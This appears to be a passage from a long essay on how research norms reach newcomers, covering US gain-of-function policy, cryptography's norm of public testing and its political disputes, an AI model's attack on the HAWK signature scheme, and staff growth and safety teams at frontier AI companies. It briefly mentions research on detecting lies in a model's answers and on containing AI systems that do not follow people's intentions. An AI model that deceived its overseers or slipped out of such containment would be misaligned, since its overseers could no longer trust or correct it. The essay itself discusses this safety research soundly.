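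Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can go ahead only after a new national review body confirms that it doesn't meet the definition. Anyone who breaks the rules, or fails to notice and report that a project has become dangerous, can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work of this kind, but institutions that take federal funds must report it every year. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

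The government argues that the risks of some experiments clearly outweigh any benefit, and that nobody should do them anywhere. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him saying that this policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall now thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that biosafety experts have similar fears about outbreak preparedness. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research, again proposing careful handling as a substitute for restraint.

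Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that suspended projects must stay suspended until the guidance and the review body are both in place. In mid-November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the guidance as pending and the projects as paused.

The policy could affect newcomers mainly through its paperwork. By January 2027 institutions that receive federal life science money must give researchers yearly training on dangerous gain-of-function research. The lead scientist on every federal life science proposal must also state in writing whether the work qualifies. Rappert and Dando found that biologists rarely thought about misuse when no form or committee prompted them to, and the written statement will now do so. But the definition depends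 on what "could" happen and how bad it would be, so supervisors will have to interpret it for their students. Supervisors who regard the policy as political interference may teach students to treat it as a formality. A virologist who started a doctorate in 2011 has worked under at least four different policy regimes, while the basic rules for a level 3 laboratory have hardly changed.

### Who takes which side

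If supervisors pass on restraint as they pass on technique, a virologist's opinion of these experiments should resemble their supervisor's. Nobody seems to have measured this. No survey appears to have compared the views of younger and older virologists either, or of those who study influenza and those who study, say, HIV.

Epidemiologists and public health specialists were prominent among the Cambridge group's signatories, while virologists and other microbiologists dominated those of Scientists for Science. Epidemiologists may find a small chance of a pandemic easier to imagine, and laboratory researchers have more to lose from a ban. But Simon Wain-Hobson, one of the most persistent critics of the influenza experiments, is a virologist who made his name in HIV research. The lists are even weaker evidence of how views differed by age, because junior researchers have good reason not to sign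 a public statement that might annoy a future employer.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether supervisors pass on their views about which experiments to do. They could match the signatories of the 2014 and 2023 statements to their doctoral supervisors and compare them with virologists who signed nothing. Even a strong match between students' and supervisors' views wouldn't prove that supervisors had persuaded anyone, since students who dislike an experiment can choose a laboratory that doesn't do it.

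## Cryptography: public testing of ciphers and the dispute over the field's political duties

Cryptographers agree that nobody should rely on a cipher until other people have spent years trying to break it. This norm is as firm as the one virologists share about how to handle a dangerous virus. But while virologists argue about which experiments to do, cryptographers disagree about their duty to the public. Several of the academics who founded the open field in the 1970s and 1980s thought they should defend ordinary people's privacy against governments, and it is much less clear that later cohorts agree.

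### Why designers publish their ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Nobody has proved that any of the ciphers in everyday use is secure. The main evidence for their security is that capable people have tried to break them and failed. Designers can't supply this evidence alone, because they tend to overlook the same weaknesses when testing a cipher as they did when inventing it. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the weaknesses either, because a broken cipher still works for its users, and an eavesdropper who can read their messages has good reason to keep quiet.

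In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, since users can change a key quickly but may need years to replace a design. Modern cryptographers went further and concluded that designers should publish their ciphers and invite attacks.

One objection to publishing ciphers is that it also helps attackers. A large agency such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has enough skilled staff to test its ciphers in private. Most other organisations do not, and their secret designs have a poor record. In 2023 Dutch researchers reverse-engineered the ciphers in TETRA, a radio system used by police forces. The ciphers had been secret for more than 25 years, and the researchers found that one had, in effect, a key short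 enough for an ordinary computer to guess. The European standards body responsible for TETRA decided that year to publish the ciphers.

### How each cohort learns the norm

Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a standard textbook, presents Kerckhoffs's principle in its first chapter and then shows students how to break several historical ciphers. In 1998, the security writer Bruce Schneier warned beginners more bluntly that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves.

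Young researchers can also build a reputation by breaking other people's work. In early 2022 Ward Beullens, who had recently finished his doctorate, showed that a laptop could break Rainbow, a finalist in an American standards competition, in a weekend. Later that year two researchers in Belgium published an attack that broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world adopts, has run public competitions to choose cryptographic algorithms since the 1990s. Teams submit designs, anyone can try to break them, and NIST drops the weaker ones over several rounds.

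| Purpose | Call for designs | First-round candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data (the Advanced Encryption Standard, AES) | 1997 | 15 | Rijndael, by two young Belgian researchers, chosen in 2000 |
| Fingerprinting data (SHA-3) | 2007 | 51 | Keccak, chosen in 2012 |
| Resisting quantum computers | 2016 | 69 | First three standards published in 2024 |
| Further digital signatures that resist quantum computers | 2022 | 40 | Nine candidates in the third round in May 2026 |

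In the latest competition, NIST posts every relevant comment on a candidate in full. Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, asked the competition's mailing list for more attacks on the candidates and said that earlier attacks had helped to decide which designs became standards and to correct mistakes in others.

The competitions make the norm easy to follow for everyone except the designer whose cipher fails. A researcher who breaks a cipher gets a publication and often has one fewer rival. A biologist who postpones an experiment gets neither benefit, which probably explains much of the difference in how well the two norms have lasted.

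However, a standard can stay in place after open testing finds a flaw in it. In 2006 NIST approved Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output. The NSA had supplied the constants. Most cryptographers avoided Dual EC, but NIST, which enforced the norm of public testing, did not follow it and kept the method as a standard. NIST dropped Dual EC only after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013 that renewed suspicion of a deliberate back door.

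### The quarrel over the Data Encryption Standard

In 1975 the US government published a proposed cipher for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University objected that its key was too short. Soon afterwards they introduced public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

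The DES key had 56 bits, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Diffie and Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every key in about 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average. They estimated that it would cost about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford but a criminal could not. Each extra bit would have doubled an attacker's work with very little burden on users.

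Officials answered that the machine would be far more expensive and couldn't be ready for many years, and they adopted the short key in 1977. A Senate committee later found that the NSA had convinced IBM that the shorter key was sufficient. Diffie and Hellman may have been too optimistic about 1970s technology, but they were right about where it was heading. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

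Diffie and Hellman's argument combined both norms, since they were testing a published cipher, as cryptographers should, and telling the public that a government agency might have an interest in weak protection.

The quarrel also led a generation to learn how to attack ciphers by working on DES. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's Don Coppersmith then disclosed that the designers had known of the method in 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. The NSA's involvement had therefore left DES with a short key but a strong design, and outsiders took about 16 years to discover the design's strength.

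### The dispute over review before publication

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that researchers who presented cryptography papers at an international meeting might be breaking arms export laws. The NSA said Meyer had acted alone. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were about to present papers at such a meeting. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman to speak in their place, because a long court case would harm a student's career more than his. The students stood beside Hellman while he presented their work.

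Szilard noticed in 1940 that keeping results secret hurt a beginner more than an established physicist. In 1977, publishing them was likewise riskier for beginners, and a tenured professor took on the risk. This matches the best supervision described in the surveys of research integrity, in which senior researchers follow the norm in front of students at possible risk to themselves.

In 1978 the US government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then began arguing in public that some cryptography papers could damage national security, either by revealing how to break foreign codes or by prompting other countries to improve theirs. He asked for a way to see papers before they were published.

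The American Council on Education set up a group of academics and the NSA's lawyer to consider the request. In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary scheme in which authors would send relevant manuscripts to the NSA, which would explain any objection. An advisory committee could hear disputes, and authors could still publish if the agency objected. Hellman supported the proposal, while Davida wrote a dissent arguing that even voluntary review would harm open research and therefore the protection that ordinary computer users needed.

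Some researchers sent in papers for several years, many never did, and the arrangement fell into disuse. Compliance was not a condition of grants, as it was under the rules for recombinant DNA. The wartime physicists had controlled a few journals, but cryptographers could publish in many places and countries. They also had less reason to trust the NSA as a reviewer, because a paper that helped the public keep secrets could make the agency's own work harder. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by Merkle after the NSA objected. Someone passed a copy to the programmer and activist John Gilmore, who defeated the restraint by posting it online.

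Newcomers took the founders' side of the argument in the next decade. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip, a government design that would have let officials obtain the keys to encrypted telephone calls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program, and won in two courts before officials relaxed the export rules. Bernstein followed a norm of public duty despite the personal burden of a lawsuit, but two well-known people reveal little about the rest of their cohort.

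### The same authors, eighteen years later

In 1997 eleven specialists, among them Diffie, Blaze, Gilmore, Schneier and Ronald Rivest, published a report on proposals to give governments access to encryption keys. They argued that any such system would give thieves new places to attack, be very complicated to build, and cost a great deal. After the FBI renewed its request for access in 2014, a group of 15 published *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), which argued that the dangers had grown because much more of life now depended on computers.

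All eleven people who signed the first report also signed the second. Of the four new signatories, Susan Landau and Daniel Weitzner had been active in the same debate in the 1990s. Only Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University and Michael Specter, then a junior researcher at MIT, clearly belonged to a later cohort. In 2021 ten of the original eleven were among 14 researchers who criticised plans for scanning private messages on people's phones.

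This shows impressive continuity among individuals, but it is ambiguous evidence about the profession because the organisers were not trying to represent the field. They brought back the earlier group partly so that it could point out that it had been right the first time, and famous authors attract reporters, as Russell and Rotblat knew.

Open letters give a better idea of how widely cryptographers share the opinion. More than 50 American researchers signed one against mass surveillance in January 2014, and more than 300 scientists from many countries signed one in 2023 against a European proposal to scan messages. Many of them were too young to have taken part in the 1990s. But adding one's name takes a minute, while writing the reports took months, and for that the field kept relying on largely the same people. (The loss of any of them therefore matters. Ross Anderson of Cambridge, an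 author of all three reports, died in 2024.)

Not all cryptographers think the public interest lies in keeping governments from reading encrypted messages. Police officials argue that encryption shields terrorists and people who abuse children, and a cryptographer can honestly conclude that some form of access would be worth the risk. The NSA also employs many mathematicians, who may well see breaking foreign codes as a duty to the public, much as Livermore's designers saw building deterrent weapons.

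### Rogaway's two literatures

In December 2015, Rogaway told an audience of cryptographers that their field had largely abandoned the founders' concern. He wrote that most of them regarded cryptography as "a fun, deep, and politically neutral game", and that most seemed to feel that Snowden's revelations of mass surveillance had nothing to do with them.

He distinguishes overt politics, such as campaigning, from implicit politics, which scientists engage in whenever their technical work changes who has power over whom, whether or not they intended it. He argues that cryptographers can't avoid implicit politics, because encryption determines who can read whose messages, and that they ought to take responsibility for it. The first claim is hard to dispute, but people who accept it may still choose different sides.

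Rogaway compared the influence of two early papers to show that the field had split. In 1981 David Chaum addressed surveillance directly by describing a way to send email through a series of computers that shuffle the messages, so that an observer can't tell who is writing to whom. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined secure encryption mathematically, requiring that the scrambled message give an attacker no practical help in working out anything about the original. Their paper became a foundation of the theory that most academic cryptographers now learn.

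Rogaway compared the ten most cited papers that cite Chaum with the ten most cited that cite Goldwasser and Micali, and found that the two sets had no journal or conference in common. He saw this as a sign that work on privacy had grown into a separate community, leaving the mainstream to study problems that mattered mainly to other cryptographers.

Chance is unlikely to explain the lack of shared venues. If all 20 papers were drawn at random from a single pool spread evenly over 20 venues, the probability that the two groups of ten had no venue in common would be under 1%. With 50 venues it would be about 13%, but a field's leading papers usually appear in far fewer venues. So the leading papers of the two literatures probably formed separate groups.

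The two lines of work may have separated for reasons other than politics. Research on hiding who talks to whom involves building and measuring networks, so its results suit conferences on computer systems and privacy, while definitions and proofs suit theory conferences. The original papers had also appeared in different kinds of venue, one in a general computing magazine and the other at a theory conference. One could probably find the same gap between two papers with no political difference, such as one on faster chips for encryption and one on the mathematics of factoring, but Rogaway's comparison includes no such pair as a control. Highly cited papers also tend to define a specialty, so the top ten may look more separate than the thousands of ordinary papers below them.

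The method also measures where people publish rather than what they believe. Chaum founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the mainstream's professional body, whose bylaws list serving the public welfare as one of its purposes. Rivest has published a great deal of mainstream cryptography, but he also signed all three reports on access to messages, and a citation count would miss that public work.

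Rogaway's more direct evidence comes from his own department. In nearly 20 years of advising, he found that computer science undergraduates almost never considered the social value of an employer's work when choosing a job. When he asked candidates for faculty posts about a computer scientist's ethical responsibilities, some didn't seem to understand the question. If they didn't, they couldn't have stated the norm, which is the weakest test of whether it had been passed on to them. These are one professor's recollections, and only some of the students and candidates were cryptographers, but the candidates had good reason to give a respectable answer if they knew one.

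Teaching materials also give more weight to technical principles than to political disputes. Students learn Kerckhoffs's principle in the first weeks of a course and use it in every exercise afterwards. A lecturer who likes history may mention the Clipper chip as an anecdote, but exams don't test it.

### Replies to Rogaway and changes since Snowden

Rogaway urged cryptographers to choose problems with ordinary people's needs in mind and to think hard before accepting military money. Theorists can reasonably reply to the first request that nobody can predict which abstract ideas will protect people. For example, zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser and Micali helped to invent, let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. For decades they interested mostly theorists, but engineers now use them. Virologists defend basic research with a similar argument,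 and both arguments have the weakness that they could justify almost any project.

A different reply was that Rogaway hadn't gone far enough. In an invited lecture at the IACR's main conference in 2020, Seny Kamara of Brown University argued that cryptographers mostly serve governments, companies and people much like themselves, and rarely ask what marginalised groups need. The invitation is some evidence that mainstream cryptographers had become more willing to listen.

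The association had taken a position before Rogaway spoke. At a meeting in Copenhagen in May 2014, its members adopted a resolution that "repudiates mass surveillance and the undermining of cryptographic solutions and standards" and calls for faster work on privacy. The resolution was not binding, but it established that a member who worked against surveillance had the profession's approval, and such approval helps turn an expectation into a norm. The vote is also some evidence against Rogaway's claim that most cryptographers felt uninvolved, although members who attend and vote may care more about the issue than other cryptographers.

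Encryption then spread quickly. From late 2015 a non-profit group gave websites free certificates for encrypted connections, and in April 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of about a billion users. Engineers had begun both projects before Rogaway's essay appeared, so it can't have caused them, and work on the certificates had started even before Snowden's leaks. The projects show that the public-duty norm had survived among people who build systems, even if it had weakened among theorists. The leaks increased interest in encryption, just as public alarm had increased interest in the physicists' campaigns. But the engineers, unlike the physicists, could act on their concern by building products that kept protecting people after the alarm had faded.

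### HAWK

The norm of open testing faced a severe test in 2026, when an AI model defeated HAWK, a digital signature scheme that human experts had passed. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break the signatures in common use. *On the quantum security of HAWK* (2023) names the designers as Ducas, Postlethwaite, Pulles and van Woerden.

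NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK remained in the competition after another 18 months of evaluation. But a message in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on the competition's forum, quotes NIST's view that HAWK's main challenge would be "a more complete understanding" of its fairly new security assumptions.

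One of the designers had already raised a possible problem. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) described a new approach that an attacker might explore, though they judged that it did not currently affect HAWK's security. By publishing a possible way to defeat their own design, the designer followed the norm well beyond what the competition requires.

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a way to make that kind of attack work. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialize in this branch of cryptography. The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. The full-size versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

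Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, with code that anyone could run against a small version of HAWK that the designers had provided as a target. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They explain on their website, *Hawk*, that simple repairs, such as doubling the sizes involved, would leave it uncompetitive with existing alternatives. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack's effect before withdrawing the scheme, and that NIST then marked it as withdrawn.

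The designers had little choice but to comply, and they gave up several years' work without a public fight. The code was public, their competitors could run it, and NIST would have reached the same conclusion. For anyone trying to preserve a norm, perhaps the most useful feature of the case is that the process didn't depend on the designers being unusually honest.

The attack also exposed a weakness in open testing. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green observes that it used no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applied known tools more thoroughly. He thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Publishing a design lets others test it but doesn't ensure that they will. With 40 candidates in the first round and few specialists, some were bound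 to get less attention than their long survival suggested.

AI models can supply much of the missing scrutiny, but they may also disrupt how newcomers learn. Beullens and others built their reputations by finding attacks, and a student now has to compete with a model that can do this in days. Checking the results still takes people a long time. On the same day, Anthropic published an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES. The model came up with the main idea within about three days, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Students may increasingly learn by checking attacks that models find. That would preserve the habit of distrust, although it's less likely to build a student's reputation.

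### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026

Because nobody relied on HAWK, Anthropic could publish everything without endangering anyone. In the same post, it asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography already in use, and said that universities, governments and industry would have to answer that question together.

The question became urgent within months. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. They also said they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They didn't name the affected systems and said they would not publish their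 methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The companies defended the research itself on the field's traditional grounds, writing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Whether the secrecy is compatible with that principle depends on whether it ends. Cryptographers have long accepted a delay between finding a flaw and publishing it, so that the people affected can protect themselves. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers some weeks' notice. Such delays usually end in publication, but the joint statement gives no date or condition for it. Even the physicists' committee of 1940 planned to print the papers it withheld, with their original dates.

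There is a good case for a longer delay here. An organisation can fix a faulty program in days, but replacing cryptography throughout the internet takes years, and attackers could use a published method for all of that time. Even the name alone could direct attackers to the right problem. Users don't strictly need the method or the name, since they can follow the advice to move to the newer standards. The two companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

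But outsiders can't test findings they can't see, so they have to trust that the danger isn't immediate and that the replacement standards don't share the weakness. Cryptographers learned from the norm of public testing to distrust such assurances, however honest the people giving them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government have said whether the findings weaken the systems or break them, and that increasingly dire rumours spread in the absence of an answer.

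Secrecy may not last long in any case. The IBM designers' knowledge stayed out of the open literature for some 16 years, but few people outside government were looking then. In the present case, two companies separately found weaknesses within months, though they haven't said whether these were the same ones. Other laboratories also have capable models.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use. She distinguishes this from slowing the research, which she thinks wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The joint statement cites her argument about slowing research. However, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and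 Google had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026) confirmed the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* but found it unclear whether every laboratory had complied.

Independent experts who examine findings in confidence could reconcile secrecy with testing. Twenty-one cryptographers announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose a break, in late November. Its first assessment concerned a separate set of findings that Anthropic had shared privately with several cryptographers and then published on 30 November. The group found no practical danger to the standards in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, praises its work and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, but notes that the group added to the rumours by appearing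 before its statement was ready.

Green was the only member who had also signed the 2015 report on access to keys, so most of them were not the usual public voices. At least five had written their doctorates under Goldwasser or Micali, in the theoretical tradition whose researchers Rogaway thought had lost interest in the world. They came forward on a question that required their technical knowledge, and they didn't have to oppose a government, so theirs was a milder form of public duty than Diffie and Hellman's. Their involvement still suggests that theorists hadn't lost the norm altogether.

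Reuters reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look for the agency at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can ask models to break. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The agency knows more than anyone else about which foreign systems a discovery might expose, but it also benefits from weaknesses that other people haven't found, which worried Davida in 1981. Under that year's scheme, an author who disagreed with the NSA could publish anyway, but an employee who needed government clearance to do the work would have much more to lose by disagreeing.

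## AI research: growth, staff turnover and who trains newcomers

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, have to pass on their safety norms while doubling or tripling in size every year. When two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, decided to withhold their cryptographic findings, most of their staff had probably been there for less than two years. By contrast, cryptographers developed their habit of public testing over about 50 years, and level 4 laboratories admit newcomers a few at a time.

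### How fast the companies have grown

| | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | End of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 940 | 5,300 (30 September) |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | | 4,500, with a plan for 8,000 by the end of the year |

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic published its later figures as it prepared to sell shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's later figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). If OpenAI carries out this plan, at least 44% of its staff at the end of 2026 will have joined since that report.

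These totals include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, who have little to do with how a model is built or tested. The British firm Zeki Data counted only research and advanced engineering staff, using public information on 20,900 people at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that since 2022 this group has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's technical staff have therefore grown nearly as fast as the whole company.

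Far fewer people specialise in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research and another 500 on policy and related work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate was a rough count across known organisations and teams, and the numbers have probably risen since. Even if all 600 technical safety researchers had worked at Zeki's ten companies, they would have been only about 3% of the technical staff there. A newcomer at one of these companies is therefore much more likely to learn from an engineer who builds models than from someone who studies their dangers.

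### What the retention figures measure

The most widely quoted figures on staff retention come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. It put retention at 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) defines this measure as the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year, so someone who resigned after 30 months counts as retained.

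Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the figure is probably based on about a hundred people. Its two-point lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance. The thousands who joined later, when Anthropic was famous and its shares were about to become very valuable, may stay or leave for different reasons than the early employees, who chose a small company known mainly for its concern about safety.

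SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't update these figures. The nearest recent measure is Zeki's ratio of hires to departures among technical staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A company that hires quickly gets a high ratio even if its people leave at an ordinary rate, so the ratios exaggerate differences in how well companies keep their staff. Combined with the companies' growth rates, the ratios imply that about 4% of Anthropic's technical staff and 14% of OpenAI's left in a year. SignalFire's figures also imply that Anthropic lost a smaller share than OpenAI, but they put both shares higher, at about 11% and 20%.

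### How many of the staff are new

The formula for the share of staff with a tenure under T years was 1 − e^(−(g+q)T), where g is the yearly growth rate and q the yearly rate of departure. For Anthropic's whole workforce, using the headcounts 1.75 years apart and SignalFire's retention figure:

g = ln(5,300 ÷ 940) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 0.99

q = −ln(0.80) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.11

This assumes that the company grew steadily between the two dates and that today's employees leave as often as the earliest ones did. The other rows in the table below use Zeki's growth rates for technical staff, again with SignalFire's retention figures.

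| | g | q | Tenure under 1 year | Under 2 years | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff | 0.99 | 0.11 | 67% | 89% | 8 months |
| Anthropic, technical staff | 0.92 | 0.11 | 64% | 87% | 8 months |
| OpenAI, technical staff | 0.68 | 0.20 | 58% | 83% | 9 months |
| Google DeepMind, technical staff | 0.24 | 0.12 | 30% | 52% | 1.9 years |

OpenAI's figures are almost the same as those of the hypothetical company that doubled every year, and DeepMind's are similar to those of the one that grew by 30%. Anthropic has about one person with at least two years' experience for every eight with less. In the anagram groups that successfully passed on their traditions, each newcomer joined three experienced members.

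Even if all 940 people Anthropic employed at the end of 2024 are still there, 82% of its staff joined after that. The estimate of median tenure is less certain. The investor Paul Kedrosky put it at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He worked from the company's age and growth, so his figure does not independently confirm the estimate.

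Departures hardly affect these results for Anthropic. If nobody left, the share of staff with under two years' tenure would fall only from 89% to 86%. Hiring matters about nine times as much as departures for the survival of a norm there. At DeepMind, departures account for about a third of the total.

By November 2024, Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 950 people in under a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that it had deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. Participants who managed growing groups in Weber's study also learned to slow growth. But Anthropic's headcount then rose more than fivefold in 21 months, so the restraint didn't last long once there was much more money to be made.

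The table counts experienced people who have just changed employers as new. For norms that the whole field shares, the industry's growth rate is a better guide to how many people are new, and Zeki puts it at 23% a year. At that rate, allowing for some departures from the field, perhaps half its technical staff would have less than two years' experience. The field would still be young, but much less so than the table suggests.

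### Who teaches the newcomers

Many researchers learn machine learning from a university supervisor, who teaches them how to run experiments and write papers. Few university groups can afford to train a frontier model, so most professors have never had to decide whether one is safe to release. Someone with a new PhD in machine learning may know how to compare methods fairly and complete the NeurIPS checklist, but has to learn on the job how to test a model for dangerous abilities or when to stop a training run.

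Other recruits come from other companies or fields. Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic concentrated on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast". The physicists bring the norms of a field that publishes nearly everything, and the senior engineers bring those of companies that release products quickly. Experienced people need less technical help, but they have more habits to unlearn. Ranehill's experiment, in which newcomers arrived from uncooperative groups, shows how old habits can cause problems.

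Once hired, newcomers depend mainly on senior colleagues, and managers have less time for each newcomer than they used to. SignalFire (2026) finds that engineering managers at twelve large technology companies now supervise about 12 engineers each, 14% more than in 2019. At young startups the figure is about 15, an increase of 34%. The frontier AI companies may differ, although SignalFire reports that they are increasingly organised like large technology companies.

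Fellowships most resemble the close mentoring that the integrity surveys support. The best known is MATS, which began in 2021 and pairs early-career researchers with people who work on AI safety at companies, non-profits and government institutes. Its main programme lasts about 12 weeks, and many fellows continue for six months or more. It planned its summer 2026 programme for about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or little more than one fellow per mentor. Anthropic runs a fellowship of about four months in which its researchers supervise people from outside the company.

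MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of the 46% who replied, 78% were researching how to make AI systems follow people's intentions or how to contain those that don't, and about 1% were working to make AI more capable. People who have left a field are less likely to answer its surveys, so the share of all alumni working on safety probably lies between 36%, which assumes that no non-respondents do such work, and 78%. The programme leads many people into safety jobs, though applicants already wanted such work and some would have found it without help.

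Nobody seems to have measured whether a fellowship changes how people behave. MATS asks about jobs and papers in its survey, but not whether newcomers can state a safety norm, which is the weakest test of whether the norm has been passed on. Fellows can also learn to do safety research without adopting a safety norm. A fellow might spend six months learning to detect lies in a model's answers and form no view on whether a company should delay a release when the detector finds some. Mentors surely discuss such questions over lunch, but what a fellow hears depends on the mentor and where they work.

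The fellowships are also small. Two MATS programmes a year of that size would train about 240 people, while Anthropic alone has hired around 2,500 a year since the end of 2024. Most of those hires are not safety researchers, and those who never attend a safety fellowship build and sell the models.

### Teams that held safety knowledge

A company can also give a particular team the job of remembering why it should be careful. OpenAI did this in July 2023 when it set up the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

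Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar research. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over the safety work Leike had led, then moved to Anthropic that August. OpenAI had lost two sets of leaders for this work within about 13 months of setting up the team. Schulman left Anthropic within six months for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief.

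In September 2024 OpenAI formed another group, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam, to help employees and the public understand the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It was an unusually direct attempt to socialise newcomers. The group had six or seven members, about one for every 650 employees by 2026. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, made Achiam the company's "chief futurist" and gave the others different jobs there, calling this a routine reorganisation.

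Most of Superalignment's best-known members left OpenAI, taking their experience with them. The people from Mission Alignment stayed, so their knowledge remained available to anyone who asked, but a new employee rarely knows whom to ask. Biosafety officers keep their norm going partly because training each cohort is their job, whereas former team members who now work on something else have no such duty.

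The argument for breaking up separate safety teams is reasonable. Having such a team can let everyone else assume that safety isn't their job, and experts spread through the company might influence more decisions. The argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had reported what the dispersed members went on to do and whether other teams' practices changed.

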